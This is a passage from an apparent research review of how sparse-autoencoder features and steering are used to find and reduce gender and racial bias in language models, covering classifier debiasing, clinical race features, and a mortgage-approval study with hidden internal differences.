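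Researchers should include questions whose answers ought to stay the same when they intervene on a feature, and questions whose answers ought to depend on gender. They can also measure how much the intervention changes the whole distribution over next words. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a word's probability before the intervention and q its probability afterwards. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies this check to each feature. If intervening on a feature barely changes the choice between "doctor" and "nurse" but greatly changes the rest of the distribution, the feature is a poor candidate for a gender feature.

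A feature's effect can also vary between contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma 2 2B in many different prompts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few features had the same kind of effect each time. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, which makes sense because the effect of copying depends on what there is to copy. An average over templates could hide such variation. If patching a feature adds 0.5 to m in half the templates and subtracts 0.5 in the other half, the average is zero.

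### What should a control match?

Any large enough change to a vector will alter the answer, so testing a feature requires comparing its effect with that of other changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares directions derived from contrasting pairs of examples with three controls. One control has the same length as the real direction. Another is derived from the same examples with shuffled labels. The strictest changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, measured by KL divergence. The real directions shifted behaviour in the intended way by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't fully explain the effects, though another direction might work equally well.

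The choice of what to match can affect the result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, patched groups of SAE features between sentences that call for different answers, such as "is" and "are". They computed the feature activations both with the SAE's own encoder and with a procedure that refits them to the model's vector. The patches differed in size as well as direction, so the researchers rescaled the refitted ones before comparing their effects.

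In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's patches switched the model to the other sentence's answer in 175 of 304 new test cases. Refitted patches of the same length as the encoder's failed to produce 11 of those switches and produced one new one. Refitted patches with the same KL divergence as the encoder's gave the same result as the encoder's in every case. Matching only length might therefore have made the way of computing activations seem more important than it is.

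Matching the length separately at each token can work better than matching the KL divergence. In 24 cases where Gemma 2 2B had to choose between "himself" and "herself", Zhang and colleagues found a remaining difference in effect of 0.012 with per-token matching, 0.047 with KL matching and 0.085 when they matched the total length. KL matching also depends on the output the experiment is meant to explain, because the distribution includes the probabilities of "himself" and "herself". When the researchers left out the two answer words, agreement improved on the original refitted patches for "is" and "are" but worsened for "himself" and "herself". There are too few gender cases to tell which control is best for them, so a study should state which one it used and check whether another changes the result.

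### Do SAE features steer well?

Even a well-controlled test may show that a feature has little effect. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods could make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. For each of four layers, two in each model, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. The researchers chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

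Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAE features did worse than difference-in-means vectors. Arad and colleagues replied that the features were badly chosen. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make certain words more likely. One input feature, in layer 8, responded to "primary", and turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school". An output feature in layer 22 promoted "hair", and at the right strength it made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

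To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues turn a feature up while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then check whether the words that its direction should promote become more likely. Features that passed this test steered better. The table gives scores out of 2 for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
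| Difference in means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the AxBench scores when they use filtered features. Only part of this improvement came from filtering, because their unfiltered features already scored much higher than those in AxBench. Filtering raised the score by a further 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Every concept in AxBench comes from one feature's label, so removing features may also have removed the harder concepts from the average. The filtered features still scored only about half as high as prompting.

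A readable feature isn't necessarily a useful one either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts would activate the feature, and how well the SAE's features steered the model, as scored by AxBench. The rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.30 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how well a single feature's label predicts its effect.

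AxBench's steering scores measure whether a feature can make a model write about a concept, while patching measures how much of the difference between the model's two answers to a minimal pair passes through the feature. A feature in an early layer that responds to the name "Maria" might never make the model write about someone named Maria, but could still affect its choice between "doctor" and "nurse" through features in later layers. Researchers who discard features with poor steering scores before patching may therefore discard the ones that explain the difference.

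## What happened when bias-related features were removed or amplified?

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 ablated or steered features connected with gender, race or other social attributes. Their results range from near-complete removal of a bias to almost no effect, depending partly on how the researchers chose the features and how simple the task was.

### A profession classifier that had learned gender

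The clearest success comes from Marks and colleagues, who built two classifiers that were almost certain to pick up a gender bias. They trained one on internal vectors from Pythia-70M and the other on internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B, using biographies from Bias in Bios. The training set included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers could get every example right by sorting people by gender. They then tested both classifiers on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

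Their method for removing the bias is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's predictions on the training biographies, and keep those with the largest effects. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
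3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies while those features stay at zero.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. "Gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50. "Worst group" is the accuracy on profession for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

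| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
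| Features chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The first two columns show how heavily the original classifier relied on gender. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses:

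profession = (a + b) / 2

gender = (a + 100 − b) / 2

By this calculation, the original Pythia classifier was right for 99.3% of the people who fitted the training pattern (a) and 24.5% of the others (b). After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were 95.1% and 91.1%.

In Gemma, removing the features made the two figures almost equal (77.5 and 74.5), but one group was still at 50.0 percent. The classifier had probably started to favour one profession regardless of gender. Retraining fixed this without bringing the gender bias back, even though gender still predicted every answer in the training data.

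The controls make this result convincing for the task. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, which requires labels that SHIFT doesn't use. Removing neurons worked worse, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to identify the profession. A rival method classifies biographies only by how similar the model's vectors are to vectors for a list of concepts. It did better than SHIFT in Gemma before retraining, with 90.2 percent accuracy on profession, but SHIFT was ahead in both models after retraining.

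However, the task may be too easy. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* points out that the method could succeed even if SAE features only responded to particular words. As evidence, it describes a classifier that uses a different model's embeddings, taken before any layer has run. After training on the biased biographies with gendered words deleted, this classifier reached 92.7 percent accuracy on the unbiased set, compared with 89 percent for a classifier trained on unbiased data. This was a single run, and the approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings.

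Deleting words only helps if someone already knows which words are the problem. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where nobody knows this, but in this experiment they knew the bias was about gender when they judged the features. In a harder test, the people judging the features would not know what the bias was.

### Steering beyond a feature's topic

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests on a full-sized chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet, instead of a small classifier. The researchers tested 29 features from the SAE with 34 million features, choosing them by the texts that activated them. Most had labels about social groups, discrimination, political views or neutrality, and a few were about other topics, such as Asian food.

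They steered with each feature by adding its direction to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured damage to the model's abilities with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, which brought the number of bias types to eleven.

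Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, using a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". They asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a note about nursing being historically dominated by women. At 12, it rambled about elementary school teachers.

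In this example, a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias made the model choose "she" for a nurse. The gender bias score on BBQ also increased by 10 percent as the feature's strength rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender, which raised its bias score on BBQ. Another explanation is that the label describes the topic of the texts that activate the feature but not the direction of its effect.

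The same feature increased the age bias score by 13 percent, more than it increased the gender bias score, although it doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. On the immigration questions, a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, while a feature for opposition to abortion increased it by 21.6 points.

This second result may reflect an association the model learned from its training text, since opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics. Prompts had a similar side effect. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16 percent of the time when Durmus and colleagues told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51 percent of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. Some of the "off-target" effects may therefore come from associations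 that any method of changing the model's views would bring out.

Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy. However, a related feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 percentage points.

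Anthropic calls the results mixed and preliminary. The researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, which makes small effects hard to detect. They also steered the model while it read the question, which might have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered. The 29 features and eleven kinds of bias gave 319 combinations to examine. Neither the study nor its appendix describes a control with random directions.

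### Features that respond to a group and features that affect the answer

Anthropic chose features by the texts that activate them, while Marks and colleagues started from features with a large effect on the answer. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared these two approaches in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to label each one with a gender, one of four races or, for occupations, one of five levels of education. They used 400 names and 41 occupations.

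Names carry some information about gender and race, so a model should be able to do the name tasks. But you can't tell a person's race from their occupation, so a model that always labels engineers "Asian" is relying on a stereotype. Shan and Mueller wanted to reduce such stereotyping without making the model worse at the name tasks.

They ranked SAE features in two ways:

- **By correlation:** how closely the feature's activation tracks whether the label is, for example, "Black".
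- **By estimated effect:** how much the feature changes the log-probability of the label's first token, estimated with integrated gradients.

They then set the top 100 features in each layer to zero at the last token of each name or occupation. They measured bias as the KL divergence between the distribution of labels each occupation received and a reference distribution, averaged over occupations. The reference was equal shares for gender and race, and US labour statistics for education. A lower score means less bias by this measure.

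| Task that supplied the features | Bias measured | Before | Chosen by effect | Chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Race of occupations | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Race of occupations | Race of occupations | 0.910 | 0.700 | 1.011 |
| Gender of names | Gender of occupations | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Gender of occupations | Gender of occupations | 0.686 | 0.662 | 0.690 |
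| Education of occupations | Education of occupations | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

For race, choosing features by their effect was clearly better than choosing them by correlation. Removing the high-effect features found with the name task lowered the bias score by 34 percent, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9 to 92.9 percent. Removing the features that correlated with race raised the bias score by 24 percent. When the correlated features came from the occupation task, accuracy on names also dropped to 81.1 percent. Removing the name-task features selected by both methods almost doubled the racial bias score, to 1.784.

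For education, removing the features with the largest effect instead raised the bias score by 75 percent, because the model gave the most common answer, "Bachelor", for many occupations. It had labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75 percent of the time and "Master" 25 percent, and now chose "Bachelor" every time. For counsellors, "Bachelor" rose from 25 to 86 percent. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". The features had apparently helped the model to tell occupations apart.

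Removing the correlated features lowered the education score by 31 percent, but a lower score wasn't always an improvement. The model had labelled lawyers "Doctoral" every time, which is reasonable in the United States, where lawyers normally need a professional doctorate. After the removal, it chose "Doctoral" only 43 percent of the time and "Bachelor" 29 percent of the time.

These results matter for lists of features drawn from minimal pairs, because ranking features by how much they differ between two groups is a form of choosing by correlation. For two groups of equal size, a feature's correlation r with group membership follows almost exactly from its Cohen's d:

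r = d / √(d² + 4)

A larger d always gives a larger r, so the two measures rank features in the same order. Ranking features by d across pairs of Black and White names is therefore essentially the rule Shan and Mueller used, and removing the top features made racial stereotyping worse. Their names came from mixed lists instead of minimal pairs, and minimal pairs could produce a better list of features. But cleaner pairs only make it more certain that a feature responds to race, without showing whether the model uses that feature when it assigns a race to engineers.

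The advantage of choosing features by their effect is also limited. Nearly all of the drop in the average gender score, from 0.686 to 0.644, came from three of the 41 occupations. The scores for cook, CEO and supervisor fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, which together lowered the average by 0.041. The other occupations hardly changed. Racial bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

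Removing the features chosen by effect also made the output less fluent. Perplexity rose by an average of 30 percent, compared with 4 percent for correlated features. When the model had to write the label before the name or occupation, removing race features increased racial bias, regardless of how the features were chosen.

Shan and Mueller also tried the gender features on Winogender. On the 240 sentences that go against occupational stereotypes, accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.6 percent with features chosen by effect and to 78.6 percent with those chosen by correlation. The two results differ by only two or three sentences. Without random features for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on either method.

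The features with the largest effects had labels about dates and numbers, programming syntax, and technical or academic language, so no one searching the labels for bias would have found them. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence, which it then associates with certain groups. A simpler explanation is that the prompts required a strict list format, and features for code and numbers help the model produce one. The loss of fluency fits this explanation but doesn't rule out Shan and Mueller's.

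An experiment on images is a reason not to reject difference-based rankings altogether. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, removed gender features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured the gender balance of the photographs it retrieved. Removing features chosen with a trained classifier raised the average bias score from 0.11 to 0.26, though results varied widely between runs. Removing the features whose activations differed most between photographs of men and women lowered the score from 0.11 to 0.06, but also left the model barely better than chance at recognising hair colour in the group where it did worst (0.53, where guessing gives 0.5).

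### A feature for Black patients

In healthcare, unlike in lists of occupations, race can be relevant to some questions and irrelevant to others. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for racial features in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran hospital discharge summaries for Black and White patients through each model, recorded every feature's maximum activation, and trained a classifier on these values to predict the patient's race. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race.

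In both models, the most predictive feature had a label about African Americans. On its own, it separated Black from White patients moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. (This is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient's summary activates the feature more than a White patient's, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Some of the texts that activated the feature most mentioned race. Others concerned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure during pregnancy), and still others concerned cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and confrontations with the police.

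Ordinary feature labels were often misleading for clinical text. One feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to replacements of heart valves and tubes. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical text.

Next, they steered with the racial feature while each model read a summary of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. The prompt also asked the models to state the patient's race, and they usually gave the one that matched the steering, but their explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

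Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race, but the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police. Amplifying it may therefore have suggested violence directly, as well as through race. They also chose the steering strength partly by how often it produced a "yes", so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary notes. The result still shows that the feature connects race with violence inside the model, which is troubling in itself.

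Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, 500 times per condition, and counted how many of the patients were Black:

| Condition | Model | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
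| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the feature to zero reduced the share more than the instruction did. However, the researchers also replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstruction, which may have caused some of the reduction.

The more realistic tasks used minimal pairs. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or its White counterpart into the same patient note and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" differed significantly by race in all five combinations of task and model. The largest gap was 0.51, for uterine fibroids in the 9B model. If "yes" and "no" were otherwise equally likely, a gap of that size would raise the probability of "yes" from 50 to 62 percent. On Q-Pain, the 2B model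 favoured Black patients and the 9B model favoured White ones.

This time, the researchers set every feature labeled as race-related to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and stayed the same in the other three cases. Removing race features in five layers at once didn't help. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

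The study also reports that removing the features changed the overall score by at most 2.9 percent, but that figure is a poor measure of bias. If the score were 5.00 for a White patient and 5.15 for a Black patient, lowering the second score by just 2.9 percent would close the gap. The change in the racial gap itself is better evidence, and it was also small.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race may be spread over more features and mixed with clinical information. If so, removing more features could also remove facts a doctor needs. Alternatively, the SAE may leave much of the relevant information in its error term.

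### Can activating texts predict a feature's effect?

| Study | Model | How the researchers chose features | Intervention | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B | By effect, then by human judgement | Removal | Removed nearly all gender bias from a classifier | Deleting gendered words may work as well |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | By activating texts | Steering up and down | Changed bias scores, sometimes in unexpected directions or on other topics | Noisy estimates and no random directions |
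| Shan and Mueller | Gemma 2 9B | By correlation or by effect | Removal | Effect worked better for race, correlation for education | Results depended on the order of the answer |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | By predicting race, then by label | Steering and removal | Strong effect from steering, little from removal on clinical tasks | One layer in most tests, and one hospital's data |

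The texts that activated a feature were a useful guide to the effect of amplifying it. The feature for Black patients responded to text about violence, and amplifying it made the models predict violence. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50 points. The texts were a less reliable guide to the direction of the effect, as the "gender bias awareness" feature showed, and to which other topics would be affected.

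The effects of amplifying a feature, known as steering, were a poor guide to the effects of removing it. Removal takes away only the feature's ordinary activation, which can be far smaller than the amount that steering adds, and backup pathways may make up for the loss. Removal shows how much the model's normal answer depends on a feature, so it can have little effect even when steering shows that the feature can change the answer.

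Reading the activating texts worked best in SHIFT, where Marks and colleagues had already narrowed the list to features that affected the classifier. They also looked at the words each feature promoted. Applying the same approach to a list from minimal pairs would mean first estimating each feature's effect on the answer, and only then using labels to decide which effects are unwarranted.

*SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of responses that differ in format or style to find features in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training, and then suppresses those features. It concerns a preference for certain formatting, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work for racial or gender bias. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports better steering results than earlier work but describes steering as "controlled" damage that makes a model less useful in production. It suggests that SAEs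 could still help researchers understand what a model is doing.

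## Is a model biased if its features differ but its answers do not?

In most of the experiments so far, a model gave unequal answers and researchers looked for the features responsible. A model is harder to judge when it treats both members of a pair alike but its internal vectors for them differ. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England studied such a case in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* and concluded that fair answers can hide a bias that auditors ought to look for. Other researchers reserve the word "bias" for unequal treatment.

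### 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of short mortgage applications. Each application listed a name, a credit score, an income, a loan amount, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and a US county. The applications in a pair differed only in the name, with one using one of 15 names associated with Black Americans and the other using one of 15 associated with White Americans. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers, answer A to approve the loan or B to deny it, and blocked all other tokens.

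The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. McNemar's test, which measures how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least this uneven, gave p = 0.83. If the pairs are independent, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so a large bias on this prompt is very unlikely. The model also approved more people with high credit scores, which shows that its decisions depended on the content of the applications.

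The names did change the model's internal activations. The researchers took the residual stream vector at the last token of each application and, within each pair, subtracted the White applicant's vector from the Black applicant's. The average of these differences, called the difference-in-means vector v, grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race, learns not to act on it, and suppresses it in the last layer as a kind of fail-safe.

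The growth in v between layers 24 and 46 is less striking because the applicants' own vectors grew roughly in proportion. At both layers, v was about 1 percent of their length. The drop in v's length at the end may also be a change of scale, because models of this kind rescale their vectors after the last layer. Cosine similarity, which ignores scale, fell slightly in the final layer, so the two vectors in a pair pointed slightly further apart there.

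### Turning approvals into denials

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 100 of the pairs and steered the model with v:

h′ = h + αv (towards the Black average) or h′ = h − αv (towards the White average)

They tried values of α up to 40 at every second layer. The 100 pairs gave them four groups of decisions to try to reverse:

| Name | Original decision | Steered towards | Applications | Result |
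|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Approve | Black average | 32 | Nearly all became denials |
| Black | Approve | White average | 31 | Little change |
| White | Deny | Black average | 68 | Little change |
| Black | Deny | White average | 69 | Little change |

The reversals in the first row occurred at layers 18 to 24, at the highest strengths. The main weakness is that all 32 approvals used the same template, so the result may not hold for a differently worded application. The small sample matters less, because if all 32 became denials, the true reversal rate for similar applications would probably be at least 89 percent.

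The asymmetry is also puzzling, because if the model simply associated Black names with higher risk, steering towards the White average should have turned some denials into approvals, but it rarely did. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a one-way bias that no test of the answers would reveal.

The other two models they tested also treated the two groups equally and had internal differences that grew across the layers, but they responded to steering differently from Gemma. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked in later layers and mostly affected applicants with Black names, which the researchers call the exact opposite of Gemma's pattern. Taken at face value, that would suggest a hidden bias against White applicants. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering didn't reliably reverse decisions at all. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below 0.5, so the model had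 mostly stopped giving either of the requested answers. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect the model's smaller size is the reason, and don't count the failure as evidence that Llama is robust.

Gemma and Qwen may well have learned to suppress racial information in different ways, as the researchers suggest. But their disagreement could also be chance, since two models would disagree half the time if the direction of the effect were arbitrary at such high strengths.

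### What do the controls rule out?

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with placebo pairs, in which both names came from the same racial group. They found that the resulting vectors reversed far fewer approvals, and they take this as evidence that ordinary differences between names don't explain the effect.

However, the placebo vectors were also much shorter than v, and the researchers multiplied them by the same values of α. If a placebo vector is a quarter as long as v, then scaling it by α = 40 makes it only as long as v scaled by α = 10. The placebo could have failed because it had nothing to do with race or because the scaled vector was too short.

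The placebo vectors may have been short for a reason unrelated to how the model treats names. If the same 15 names can appear on either side of a pair, the differences between names cancel out in the average, however large they are. Splitting the White names into two fixed groups of seven and eight, and always subtracting one group from the other, would prevent this cancellation.

One control, v reversed, does match v in length. Subtracting 40v from the vectors of approved applicants with Black names changed few decisions, although it alters the vectors as much as adding 40v does. This rules out the simplest objection, that any change of that size makes Gemma deny a loan.

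Adding v produces denials and subtracting it makes approvals more secure, but this doesn't show that race is responsible. The same pattern would appear if v mostly reflected how rare the names are and rare names slightly lowered the score for approval. The reversed vector controls for length and the same-race vectors control for race, but neither controls for both. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report results for a same-race vector scaled up to the length of v, which would control for both, or for a set of random vectors of that length, which would show how unusual the effect is.

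Another of their experiments has the same problem. They took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46, where steering has little effect, and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at α = 10, so they concluded that the late layers contain a strong racial signal that the model has learned not to use. But vectors from later layers are longer, and the experiment compared them at equal α rather than equal length.

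### Forty times the ordinary difference

Even with perfect controls, it would be unclear what steering at this strength shows about ordinary use. Replacing a White name with a Black one moves the model's vector by v on average, so the original test of 1,500 pairs was the same experiment at a strength of 1, and it found no effect. At a strength of 40, the added vector is about 40 percent as long as the applicant's vector.

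Suppose the effect is proportional to α, and an α of 40 is just enough to cancel an approved applicant's lead (the score for A minus the score for B). Changing the name would then reduce that lead by one fortieth, or 2.5 percent. Only decisions on borderline applications would change, and most of those changes should disadvantage Black applicants. But the 22 changes were almost evenly split, and the researchers found no significant difference in the lead either. If the effect isn't proportional, there may be none until α is well above 1.

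Steering at high strength shows that later layers can respond to this direction. This would matter in practice only if something in a real prompt made the model respond more strongly to race. Steering enlarges the difference in features, while a new context is more likely to increase how much a given difference affects the answer, by making race seem relevant or the decision closer to borderline. Keeping the difference at its natural size and varying the context would therefore be more informative.

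Tripathy and Buckmann also report that adversarial instructions and light fine-tuning could make Gemma's approvals unequal. However, this mainly shows that someone can get the model to use a distinction it can make.

### Why did the SAEs find nothing?

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for the features behind the difference, using public SAEs for layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 of Gemma. They estimated how much each feature's activation changed with the race suggested by the name, holding the financial details constant, and ranked the features by the size of that change. None of the top-ranked features was related to race.

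They suggest two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features that each change only slightly, or the SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, may be too small to capture it.

A third possible explanation is that the SAE may miss the difference because it is so small. Training an SAE minimises squared error, and a difference that is 1 percent of a vector's length makes up only 0.01 percent of its squared length (0.01² = 0.0001). The SAE could leave the whole difference in its error term and barely increase the squared error. To check this, one could split v into the part that the features reproduce and the part they miss, and steer with each at the same length.

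The choice of token may matter as well. A feature for Black people might be active only at the name, so measuring at the last token, where the model is about to write A or B, could miss it. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature for Black people in hospital notes, but they took each feature's maximum activation over the whole text.

Research on automated language tests confirms that an SAE can weaken a signal of bias. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined two systems that grade the spoken English of learners. They trained a classifier to find the direction that separates, for example, native speakers of Dutch from everyone else. Then they compared it with the direction in which the predicted grade rises fastest:

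sensitivity = 1 − cos(attribute direction, direction of rising grade)

A value of 1 means the attribute has no effect on the grade, and a value below 1 means it raises the grade. In the last hidden layer of a system that reads transcripts, the value for Dutch was 0.52. When the researchers trained the classifier on SAE features and translated the result back into the model's vectors, the value rose to 0.92. The corresponding cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.08, so about five sixths of the signal was lost.

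Yet the SAE features generally made the attributes easier to recognise. An auditor who checked only whether the SAE could identify Dutch speakers might have trusted it to measure bias too. Labroo and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to tell the groups apart, while the sensitivity measure requires a direction that still lines up with the grade, and nothing in an SAE's training preserves that alignment.

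This was an extreme case, because the layer has only 20 numbers per speaker. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, the value for Dutch was 0.96 with or without the SAE. The 0.52 isn't necessarily unfair, since human examiners also gave Dutch speakers grades 0.82 points higher on a six-point scale.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts researchers haven't thought of than to acting on ones they have already chosen. If the concept is known, a simple classifier or a difference-in-means vector avoids the SAE's loss of information. An SAE's advantage is that it supplies a list of candidate concepts. A feature that misses some examples is a smaller problem when searching for new concepts, because researchers can check each candidate against the data afterwards.

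By this argument, race was the wrong kind of target for an SAE in the mortgage study, and the failure to find a racial feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent race. An SAE might be more useful for checking whether Gemma treats applicants differently for a reason nobody suspected, such as the county they live in. But an SAE can suggest only reasons that its features capture, so finding none wouldn't show that the model is unbiased.

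### Do internal measures predict unfair decisions?

If internal differences reliably predicted unequal treatment, it would be reasonable to act on them before unequal treatment appeared. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, using word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. They measured internal differences with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares distances between groups of words. For example, it can check whether male words are closer than female words to words about careers.

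Researchers made word embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving the vectors directly. They then used the embeddings to train hundreds of systems that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. If WEAT, which measures bias in embeddings, were a good guide to bias in these systems, the systems should have become more biased as the embeddings did.

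No such pattern held across tasks and languages. The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation on WinoBias sentences, which appeared for only one of the two kinds of embedding. For Spanish hate speech, some correlations were negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

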